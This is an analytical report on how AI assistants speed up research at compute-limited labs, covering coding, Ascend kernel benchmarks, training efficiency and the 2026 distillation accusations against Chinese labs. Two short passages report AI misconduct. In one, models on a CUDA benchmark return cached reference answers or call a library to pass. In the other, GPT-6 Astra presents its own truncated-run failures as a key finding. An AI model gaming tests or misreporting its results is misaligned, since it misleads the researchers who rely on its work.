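If coding takes up half the time between having an idea and knowing whether it works, making coding eight times faster makes the whole process about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed of the process.

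Checking takes up part of the remaining time. In a Harvard study of programmers summarised in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton found that AI raised the amount of code written by 30 percent and the number of pull requests, or proposed changes for colleagues to check, by 23 percent. But the average review went from 7.0 days to 10.5, reviewers left more comments on each request, and Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in finished software. A research lab may lose less of the gain to review, because code for a one-off experiment needs some checking but less than a product does. OpenAI's researchers said that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of fixing, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

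Experiments also take time and chips. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its available compute had grown too. It expects compute to become a tighter limit as agents relieve other bottlenecks. OpenAI already seems to have a backlog of experiments. In August, new security restrictions cut the chips assigned to one kind of training experiment on its Astra models by 59 percent in a week, and experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. If a lab with that much hardware can fill spare chips within days, a lab with far fewer probably has a longer queue relative to its size.

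Buntz (2025), in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, reported that Annalisa Pawlosky, a Google scientist, thinks the constraint on research is shifting from running experiments to choosing them. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers attributed every core idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that Codex had supplied key insights, according to Infobae.

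Agents can do well once someone has picked a suitable problem. Anthropic gave two researchers about a week to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they made modest progress. Anthropic's agents worked on the same problem for a combined 800 hours and came close to solving it, Business Standard reported.

Epoch AI tested judgement more directly in October by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to employees. Every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis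 than on open-ended work.

In that test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a mistake could delay a lab that is short of chips and books them weeks ahead much more than a well-equipped lab, which can rerun the experiment the same day.

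Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the employee standard either. These tests measure the quality of unaided work. A model that fails them can still save a researcher a lot of time, so the scores cannot be converted into a speed-up.

### Who the studies cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are leaders with plenty of compute. METR's trial covered open-source programmers, Chen and Stratton studied company programmers, and Epoch AI studies large models rather than building them. None of these studies measured a speed-up at a fast follower, a university or a lab with few chips. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, mentions "strong claims" by Alibaba, a follower, about AI improving itself, but sees no clear evidence yet for the more autonomous forms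 of self-improvement. Even if Alibaba's claims are right, they would not show how much slower its research would be with a different assistant.

A follower could gain less from language models than the leaders have. Waiting for chips probably takes up more of a compute-poor lab's time than of a leader's. If coding is a fifth of the process, making it eight times faster makes the whole process only 1.2 times faster. Few followers could afford to use agents as heavily as OpenAI does. A lab with 100 researchers, each using $2,400 of AI a day for 250 days, would pay $60 million a year at list prices. MiniMax spent $48 million on all its staff in the first three quarters of 2025. A lab could spend less by using cheaper models, but they might not speed up its research as much.

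There are equally good reasons to think a follower would gain more. A lab trying to reproduce a known result has a clear target and can take many of its ideas from published papers, so agents' poor judgement about what to try matters less. A follower may also have fewer experts to ask, and at a small lab agents might provide help that nobody there could give. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments reported falling attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them, so agents there partly replaced help that was already available.

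How much language models help also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents do best at monitoring training runs, and catching a failed run early saves compute. They do worst at writing the code that runs finished models, which could also save compute. Success rates on OpenAI's complicated systems may not predict success rates on a smaller lab's simpler systems well.

A bigger problem is the choice of comparison. In one OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. A follower choosing between Claude and a recent downloadable model faces a very different choice. Mantell and Stewart report that the best downloadable model scores about the same on Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. If the lag in research skills is similar, OpenAI's own results give a very rough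 idea of the difference. Its success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, seven months later. A follower limited to the older generation might therefore complete half as many of these tasks without help. That would greatly reduce the work it could delegate to agents, but for the reasons above it would slow the improvement of its models much less.

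### A study that would answer the question

A better study would vary both the assistant and the number of chips. It could build on Ho and Whitfill's proposal to give researchers random compute budgets. A funder could recruit 40 small teams from universities and start-ups, then randomly give half of them 8 H100 chips each and the other half 64 each. Each team would spend a month on each of two similar problems, such as training the best possible language model on fixed data. The team would use a leading assistant for one problem and the best downloadable model for the other, in random order.

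The comparison group should have the downloadable model rather than no AI, because that model is probably a follower's next-best tool. In the main trial, both assistants should run on outside chips so that the downloadable model does not use up a team's own compute. Another group could run the downloadable model on its own chips, to show how much of a commercial assistant's value comes from the outside chips it runs on.

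The main outcome should be the time a team takes to reach a fixed score on tests it has not seen, because followers are usually trying to reach a level that others have already passed. The best score after a month would be a useful second outcome. Lines of code and completed tasks should be used only to help explain the results. The important number is the uplift for teams with 8 chips divided by the uplift for teams with 64. If it is above 1, the better assistant helps teams with less compute proportionally more. The funder should also recruit teams with different levels of experience, because a shortage of engineers could matter as much as a shortage of chips.

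This would take 1,440 chips for two months, which is beyond most universities but small for a leading lab. Forty teams might be enough to detect only a large difference, and results from 64 chips may not hold for a lab with thousands. Chinese labs would be unlikely to take part, so the nearest substitute for them would be to compare labs that suddenly lost access to a leading assistant with similar labs that had never relied on it.

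## Help that makes scarce chips go further

A Chinese lab that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips can try to get more out of the ones it has or move some of its work to Huawei's Ascend chips. Either way, it needs low-level software that few engineers know how to write. Language models can now write some of this software. They can also help a lab adopt training methods that reach the same result with less compute.

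### From CUDA to CANN

Researchers usually write a model in a software library such as PyTorch as a series of operators, such as multiplying two matrices or rescaling a row of numbers. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one of these operators on a chip. For Nvidia chips, engineers mostly write kernels in CUDA, the programming platform Nvidia has offered since 2007. Both people and language models can learn from a huge amount of public CUDA code.

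Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, a software layer that connects libraries such as PyTorch to Ascend processors. CUDA kernels do not run on Ascend chips. CANN comes with kernels for common operators, but a lab needs new ones when it changes its model's design or the existing ones are too slow. The lab can write them in Ascend C, a language built on C++.

An Ascend core has one unit for multiplying matrices, another for working on rows of numbers, and several that move data between the chip's large main memory and its small, fast buffers. The programmer has to cut the data into tiles that fit in the buffers and schedule the copying so that the next tile arrives while the core is working on the current one. Many transfers must also align with 32-byte boundaries in memory. A mistake in any of this can stop the kernel from compiling or make it crash.

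Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculated that data movement, not arithmetic, limits speed in 63 percent of the 1,060 test cases in *CANN Bench*, a set of kernel-writing tests from Huawei. A badly scheduled kernel can therefore leave most of the chip idle. They also argue that new model designs and number formats are creating a need for new kernels faster than people can write them by hand.

Language models have the same trouble as engineers because their training data contains little Ascend C. In *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models a few examples and four attempts at each kernel. The table shows the share of kernels each model got right.

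| Model | CUDA: single operators | CUDA: combinations | Ascend C: single operators | Ascend C: combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 90% | 14% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 46% | 10% | 7% | 0% |

### How a model writes a kernel

Automatic systems improve on these results by letting the model test its code and try again. The model starts from a description of the operator, which in CANN Bench consists of the formula, the allowed input sizes and number formats, a set of test inputs, and a slow but correct reference program in Python.

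Softmax, an operator that turns a row of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1, is an example of what the model then has to plan. One sample kernel divides the rows among 32 cores and cuts each row into tiles of at most 4,096 numbers. With 1,024 rows of 16,384 numbers, each core gets 32 rows and cuts each one into four tiles. The core works on only one tile at a time, so it has to go through each row three times, first to find the largest number, then to add up the exponentials, and then to divide each exponential by the total and write out the result.

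The system compiles the draft and returns any error messages to the model. If the draft compiles, the system runs it on the test inputs and compares its answers with the reference program's. For 16-bit numbers, CANN Bench allows an average relative error of about 0.1 percent and an error of about 1 percent for the worst single value, with special rules for numbers close to zero. At least half of the test inputs have sizes that don't fit neatly into the chip's memory transfers.

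A correct kernel still has to be fast. CANN Bench warms up the chip, clears its cache and times the kernel, then scores it like this:

score = (T_old − T_limit) / [(T_new − T_limit) + (T_old − T_limit)]

T_new is the new kernel's running time, T_old is the existing Huawei software's running time, and T_limit is the shortest time theoretically possible on the hardware. If these are 70, 100 and 40 microseconds, the score is 60/90, or 0.67. Matching the existing software gives 0.5, and reaching the hardware limit gives 1. The model then gets the timings, revises its code, and repeats until it runs out of attempts.

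Models sometimes cheat on such tests. On an earlier CUDA benchmark, some submissions called Nvidia's library instead of doing the calculation, and others computed nothing and returned the reference program's answer, which was still in memory. CANN Bench forbids such shortcuts and keeps 80 test cases per operator secret.

### AscendCraft

In *AscendCraft*, Wen, Ge and colleagues (2026), from Nanjing University and Huawei, got good results by having a model first write the kernel in a simpler language they designed, rather than write Ascend C from scratch. The language keeps the important decisions, such as tile sizes and the order of copying and computing, and hides most of the fiddly details. The model uses examples that human experts wrote for similar operators.

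The model then translates its draft into Ascend C in stages. It writes the code that divides the work and launches the kernel, it sets up the buffers, and it translates the calculation. If the data do not line up with the memory boundaries, it adds padding. The system compiles the code after each stage so the model can fix errors before they accumulate.

In January 2026 the team reported testing 52 single-operator kernels from the public benchmark MultiKernelBench on an Ascend 910B2 chip. Of these, 51 compiled and 47 gave correct answers. In earlier tests on the same benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got 13 percent right when it wrote Ascend C directly. The speed comparison is with PyTorch's standard "eager" mode, which runs operators one at a time.

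| Type of operator | Kernels | Correct | At least 80% of PyTorch's speed | At least PyTorch's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 15 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Normalisation | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mathematical | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Pooling | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimiser | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reduction | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 47 | 30 | 24 |

The headline figure of 90 percent correct excludes the most important kernels, those for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a large language model. Wen and colleagues did not test them because Ascend's matrix unit needs a different style of programming. Much of the speed advantage for activation, loss and optimiser kernels came from fusion, which combines several steps in one kernel. Eager mode doesn't do this, so a kernel that beats it may still be slower than one written by a good engineer. The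 team also does not name the model that wrote the code, so it is unclear whether a Chinese lab would need an American model to repeat the results.

### Which models write Ascend code best?

Later studies name their models. Zheng and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, built EvoKernel, a system that stores working kernels, failed attempts and error messages, and learns which of these records are useful for writing the next kernel. Using EvoKernel with 30 attempts per operator, GPT-5.2 got 83 percent of the kernels right. It got 46 percent right in OpenAI's Codex and 11 percent when it made 30 separate attempts without feedback.

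EvoKernel did much less for two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 9.5 percent and Qwen3-Coder-30B 5.5 percent. On this measure, a lab that could use GPT-5.2 would have produced almost nine times as many working kernels as one limited to DeepSeek-V3.2.

But the weaker models could get much of this advantage from the memory that GPT-5.2 had built. Zheng and colleagues removed everything about the 50 operators in the test from that memory and added the rest to the weaker models' instructions, with no extra training on GPT-5.2's answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 6 to 58 percent correct, and Qwen3-Coder-30B from 4 to 32 percent. A lab might therefore need the American model only until it has built a good collection of examples.

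By July a Chinese model could do well on some kernels with good documentation. In *AgenticCANN*, a study led from City University of Hong Kong, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write six kernels. Without documentation, none of its attempts at layer normalisation worked. An explanation of how Ascend programs run raised the success rate to 40 percent, a description of the hardware's limits raised it to 60 percent, and a worked example raised it to 80 percent. It reached 90 percent when the system chose different documents for each stage. The more powerful DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced valid kernels for 8 of 14 simple operators without documentation and 12 with it.

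Only 56 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's attempts at a kernel combining addition and normalisation worked, and it never produced a correct kernel for adding a short row of numbers to every row of a larger table.

In October, the hardest kernels were still difficult for language models to write. In *Beyond Experience*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 and a library of 236 sources on Ascend programming to write kernels for the 53 operators in CANN Bench. The kernels passed 69 percent of the public test cases overall but only 35 percent at the hardest level, which includes the kind of attention kernels that large language models depend on. Two other methods using the same model passed 4 percent and 1 percent at that level. Without the library, the share of correct cases at the second-hardest level dropped from 60 to 40 percent.

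| Study | Model that wrote the Ascend code | Origin | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, January | Not named | Unknown | 47 of 52 kernels |
| Zheng and colleagues, March | GPT-5.2 | American, closed | 83% of kernels |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Chinese, open-weight | 9.5% of kernels |
| | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Chinese, open-weight | 5.5% of kernels |
| Qiu and colleagues, July | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Chinese | 12 of 14 simple kernels |
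| Chen and colleagues, October | GPT-5.5 | American, closed | 69% of test cases |

The tests differ too much to rank GPT-5.5 against DeepSeek-V4. Only the March study compared American and Chinese models on the same kernels, and newer models have since overtaken all three that it tested. The table shows that researchers at Chinese institutions have used American models to write software for the chips meant to replace American hardware. A lab could also train its own specialist model. Gao and colleagues describe one, AscendKernelGen, which raised the share of medium-difficulty kernels that compiled within ten attempts from 0 to 95.5 percent, though a kernel that compiles can still give wrong answers.

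Results on other unfamiliar hardware look quite different. *NPUEval* (Kalade and Schelle, 2025) tested models on 102 kernels for the AI processors in AMD's laptop chips. With five chances to fix errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 73.5 percent right and the Chinese open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder got 68.6 percent. AMD's processor can run ordinary C++ loops, so a model can write a correct kernel without knowing much about the hardware. But such a kernel is slow because it hardly uses the unit that processes many numbers at once. Even the best models' kernels used this unit for only about 10 percent of their running time on average, compared with the usual 10 to 30 percent for well-optimised public kernels.

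Kalade and Schelle then showed the models examples of fast kernels. Most models wrote kernels that used the hardware better but made many more mistakes, and Qwen2.5-Coder's share of correct kernels dropped to 13.7 percent. A high share of correct kernels is therefore a poor measure of how much compute a model can save.

### What a better kernel is worth

Faster kernels raise effective compute, the K in the production function, but only in proportion to the time a model spends running them. Qiu and colleagues tried their normalisation kernel on Pangu, a small Huawei language model. Normalisation took about 11 percent of Pangu's running time, and the new kernel was up to 6.65 times faster than PyTorch's version. They estimate that using it throughout would cut Pangu's running time by 8 to 10 percent. Google's AlphaEvolve saved only about 1 percent of Gemini's training time, probably because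 Google's software was already well optimised.

Speed-ups are also harder to get where the existing software is good. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's softmax kernel was slightly slower than the one it was meant to replace. EvoKernel's revisions made a typical kernel 3.6 times faster than its first correct draft, but many final versions were still slower than Huawei's existing software. On a set of 70 attention-related operators, EvoKernel produced 55 correct kernels for Ascend, of which 12 were faster than the existing software. On Nvidia chips it produced 68, of which 49 were faster.

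A missing kernel can reduce a lab's usable compute much more than a slow one. Suppose a lab has 1,000 Nvidia chips and 1,000 Ascend chips that are half as fast, and its new model uses an operator that CANN does not support. Until someone writes the kernel, the Ascend chips are nearly useless for this model. A working kernel raises the lab's effective compute by 50 percent, even if the kernel is not especially fast. If an engineer could have written the same kernel a few weeks later, an assistant's contribution is only the extra compute the lab had during those weeks.

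A leading lab that already has enough Nvidia chips gains far less from Ascend kernels than a restricted lab does. Better CUDA kernels help both, but if labour and compute are complements, the same percentage saving in compute raises research output by a larger percentage at the lab that is short of chips.

### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek is an obvious candidate for this kind of help because it is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. In the Ascend studies, researchers outside DeepSeek used language models to write Ascend kernels for DeepSeek's designs. The studies do not document any AI-written code in DeepSeek's own training software.

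Wen and colleagues tested AscendCraft on two kernels for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, a new way of linking a model's layers that DeepSeek had recently proposed. Both kernels worked on the first attempt and ran 6.6 and 3.0 times faster than PyTorch's versions. An experienced Ascend developer working with a language model then raised those speedups to 15.9 and 7.2 times within a day. One of the kernels calculates gradients, which a lab needs for training but not for running a finished model. Zheng and colleagues tried 15 kernels for the same design and got 10 right, 6 of which were faster than PyTorch.

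These results make it plausible that AI-written kernels could speed up DeepSeek's move. DeepSeek could also use its own models, which wrote the kernels in AgenticCANN, so it may not need an American assistant. But training also requires thousands of chips to exchange data reliably for weeks, and small numerical errors must not build up and ruin the run. None of the Ascend studies tested a full training run, so they don't show how much of this work a language model could do.

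### How much comes from better methods?

Better training methods can save much more compute than faster kernels. The study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that compute explains most of the differences between frontier models, also estimated how much these methods are worth. It used this equation:

ln[y / (1 − y)] = constant + b × log₁₀(C) + shared progress + developer effect + model effect

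Here y is a model's test score and C is its training compute. Shared progress covers improvements that spread to everyone over time. The developer effect, which the title calls "secret sauce", includes better data, better engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers. The model effect is whatever the other terms don't explain.

The equation can express any of these advantages as an equivalent amount of compute. An advantage that adds e to the left-hand side has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(e/b), where the estimate of b is 0.789. Shared progress between the first and last periods added 0.692, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

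Differences between developers were even larger. Compared with small developers' methods, Microsoft's were equivalent to having about 60 times as much compute. DeepSeek's were equivalent to only 2.3 times as much, which is not statistically distinguishable from no advantage. After allowing for who made the models and when, those near the top of the range were still 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Some of this gap may come from specialised models that happen to suit the test, but the gap also suggests that even good developers often train models inefficiently.

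Mertens and colleagues then broke down two kinds of progress. The table compares the best model in the first period with the best in the last. It also compares an early model that scored above 15 percent with a later, much smaller model that did the same. The last four rows show changes in the left-hand side of the equation.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
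|---|---|---|
| Test score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | About 5,000 times more | About 50 times less |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |

The right-hand column is encouraging for a follower because better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, and about half of that came from shared progress that a competent lab can learn from others. The left-hand column is less encouraging because the extra compute alone more than explains the improvement at the frontier.

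The 50-fold figure probably overstates what a lab could achieve from scratch. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, and the compute figure appears to cover only the retraining. The study also relied on outside estimates of compute for some closed models and left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Methods may matter more for reasoning models, since adding the ten excluded models made frontier progress look less dependent on scale.

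### Will poorer developers catch up?

If better methods keep spreading, a lab might not need to match the leaders' spending to get close to their results. This is the argument of Gundlach and colleagues, whose modelled developer spends $1,000 on each training run while its rival's budget grows 3.6-fold a year. They assume that a model's prediction error depends on its effective training compute, C, as follows:

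error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can remove the 1.7, which reflects the unpredictability of text itself. The rest shrinks as C grows, but each tenfold increase in C removes only 30 percent of it. Each year, cheaper hardware multiplies both developers' effective compute by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply it by another 2.8.

Both developers start with the same budget. With these numbers, the difference in their errors peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the richer developer is spending 70 times as much. After ten years it is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the difference has fallen to 0.09. The richer developer has little error left to remove, while the poorer one is still improving quickly.

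The poorer developer catches up mainly because it gets every new algorithm at the same time as its rival. If it got only the cheaper hardware, the difference after ten years would be about 0.49, more than five times as large. In this model, an assistant that explains and implements new methods could therefore matter a great deal if those methods would otherwise have reached the poorer developer late or not at all.

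The timing of the peak depends on how fast the returns to compute diminish. Gundlach and colleagues note that using an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, moves the peak from about three years to about ten. A small difference in error can also mean a large difference in ability. On a task with five steps that must all be right, a model that gets 90 percent of steps right succeeds 59 percent of the time, while one that gets 80 percent right succeeds 33 percent of the time. Competition makes this worse for the poorer lab, because a rival with a slightly better model may win most of the time.

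This seems to contradict the finding by Mertens and colleagues that labs without enough compute fall behind. Part of the explanation is timing, since their data run from late 2022 to early 2025, close to the period when Gundlach and colleagues would expect the leaders' advantage to be largest. The choice of measure also matters. In the equation from Mertens and colleagues, ten times more compute raises a score of 30 percent to 49 percent, but a score of 85 percent to only about 93 percent. Gaps on any test eventually close because no model can score above 100 percent, and they reopen when someone writes a harder test. The convergence argument is therefore more convincing for reaching a fixed level of ability than for being first at something new.

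Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting compute may not be enough to keep advanced AI from spreading, and suggest that governments might also have to control data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. A widely available assistant would make algorithms even harder to control because it can explain any published method to anyone who asks.

### Gains an assistant can pass on

Better kernels are the easiest efficiency gain for an assistant to pass on, because a lab can check them quickly on a few chips. Qiu and colleagues used two Ascend chips for each job and stopped any test that took more than an hour. Their basic repair loop used about 350,000 tokens, or word fragments, to write and improve one kernel. Even a lab with very little compute could generate that many, and a working kernel can run on every compatible chip the lab owns.

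Published training methods are nearly as easy to share. An assistant can find the relevant paper, adapt the method to the lab's code and help fix whatever breaks. A capable follower would probably adopt the most important methods anyway, so the main benefit is speed. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, adopting new ones six months sooner is worth about as much as 67 percent more chips. Followers should gain more from this help than leaders, who develop many of these methods themselves and have less delay to remove. But nobody seems to have measured how much an assistant shortens the delay, and six months may be much too high an estimate for a lab with good engineers.

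A leader's unpublished methods are harder for an assistant to pass on. It cannot reveal a data recipe that was never in its training data, though it may be able to help a lab work out a similar one. The compute needed depends on the method. Many of the improvements in Barnett's catalogue took only a few chips to develop, so a follower with a good research agent might rediscover them. The developer effect in the study by Mertens and colleagues doesn't show how much compute rediscovery would take, because it combines tricks that need little compute with lessons from very large experiments.

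Discovering a method can take far more compute than using it. A leading lab might use thousands of chips to find the settings that keep a huge model stable during training, and the result might fit in one sentence. If the lab publishes the result, an assistant can give it to every follower, and they won't need to repeat the experiments. If the lab keeps it secret, an agent can suggest plausible settings, but a small test may not show which of them will fail at full size. A follower with enough compute for only one large run would have to guess which settings to use.

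## Using a stronger model's answers as training data

A leading lab can keep its training methods secret, but its customers still see its model's answers. A follower can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation, to copy some of the leader's abilities without learning how the leader produced them. In 2026 distillation became the most disputed way for Chinese labs to benefit from American models.

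### How distillation works

According to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner runs a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In the original version, a small "student" model learns from the probability that a large "teacher" model assigns to each possible answer. If the teacher assigns a picture a 70 percent probability of showing a cat and a 25 percent probability of showing a fox, the student learns from both numbers.

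Companies that sell access to language models don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so an outside lab has to train on the text of the answers. Nathan Lambert, a US researcher who builds open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation today is mostly a way to make synthetic data.

The lab starts by collecting questions that its own model handles badly, such as maths problems or programming tasks. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. Then it throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code or comparing a final result with a known solution. Finally, it trains the student to reproduce the answers that are left. For a question x and a saved answer with n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, training reduces this quantity:

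loss = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

P is the probability the student assigns to the next token of the teacher's answer, given everything before it. The loss is small when the student already assigns a high probability to the teacher's tokens. If the answer includes the teacher's reasoning, the student is trained on each step as well as the result, so labs particularly want answers that include it.

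Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples, which they could reuse without paying OpenAI again.

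A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the ability to reuse a stronger model's answers attracts developers who are short of compute. Suppose a lab wants 10,000 correct solutions to hard problems. If its own model succeeds 1 percent of the time, it needs about a million attempts on its own chips. A stronger model that succeeds half the time needs about 20,000 attempts, all run on someone else's chips. The lab can then use the 10,000 solutions to train every model it builds.

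Training on the answers also takes little compute. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. One pass over that much text takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations for a model with 32 billion parameters, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 64 H100 chips would finish in under nine hours. Pretraining uses trillions of words, so it takes hundreds or thousands of times as long on the same chips.

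Distillation does not always work. Lambert says researchers have often seen a teacher's answers unexpectedly make the student worse, because the new data interact with the old in ways that are hard to predict. The Shanghai researchers worried that relying too much on distillation would discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### How much a student can gain

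The best public evidence comes from models that anyone can download. The table gives test scores that Epoch AI collected for DeepSeek-R1 and for several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that were trained on R1's answers. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA Diamond has PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
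| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model does well on MATH, but it gets only a third of the GPQA science questions right. Epoch AI estimates that without distillation, reaching a given GPQA score would take several times as much pretraining compute, and reaching a given MATH score would take more than a hundred times as much. A lab could therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is by choosing its test carefully.

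Epoch AI also looked for gains across many tests at once. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size using a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training method. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time, but the smaller model does noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold.

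In the table, teacher and student are both Chinese open-weight models, so a lab that lost access to every American model could still train on a stronger model's answers. American models matter only for the extra benefit they bring over Chinese teachers.

Lambert expects that extra benefit to be largest for abilities the leaders have only recently developed. In February 2026, Claude was a valuable teacher for agentic work because it was unusually good at it, while plenty of models could serve as teachers for maths. A lab that uses a downloadable teacher also usually has to run it on some of its own chips.

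### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged over 16 million messages and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mainly to copy its abilities in coding, tool use and agentic work. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

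In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers for most of them. It gave no total for the seventh lab, SenseTime.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total |
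| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic has an interest in these numbers because it competes with all these labs and supports export controls. Outsiders cannot inspect the traffic it counted, though Anthropic said other companies had seen some of the same users on their own platforms.

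The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training data a lab gained. Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers' questions while the customers thought they were using a Chinese model. Moonshot saved at least some of these answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Answering customers with Claude is not distillation, but it helps a restricted lab by freeing up its own chips.

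Still, the volumes are large. Lambert estimated that the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax in February totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming each used 10,000 to 25,000. The Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to fine-tune its model. Lambert thought the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve post-training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model.

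The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made their own accusation on 8 September, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. Moonshot alone had allegedly used 18 American models.

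The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that they said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. The objection is reasonable, although a single training run is a small part of a lab's research spending.

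A government report naming specific models is stronger evidence than a company's complaint, but the two are not fully independent. Caixin Global, a Chinese news outlet, described OpenAI and Anthropic as major champions of the investigation. The agencies' evidence also concerns how much data the companies took, which doesn't establish how much they gained, because a lab could gain little from billions of tokens or a lot from a few well-chosen examples.

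In November, Reuters, which has no AI model to protect, published its own investigation of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers, for example, had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had trained a smaller model on plans that GPT-4o wrote for teams of AI agents.

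Reuters found no written government instruction for companies to distil American models, but Beijing does encourage distillation in general. In January, eight agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses, where a small, cheap model is often good enough. The Reuters documents are good evidence that distilling American models is common, but weaker evidence about China's best models, since the published examples mostly involve smaller student models and teacher models that American companies have since replaced.

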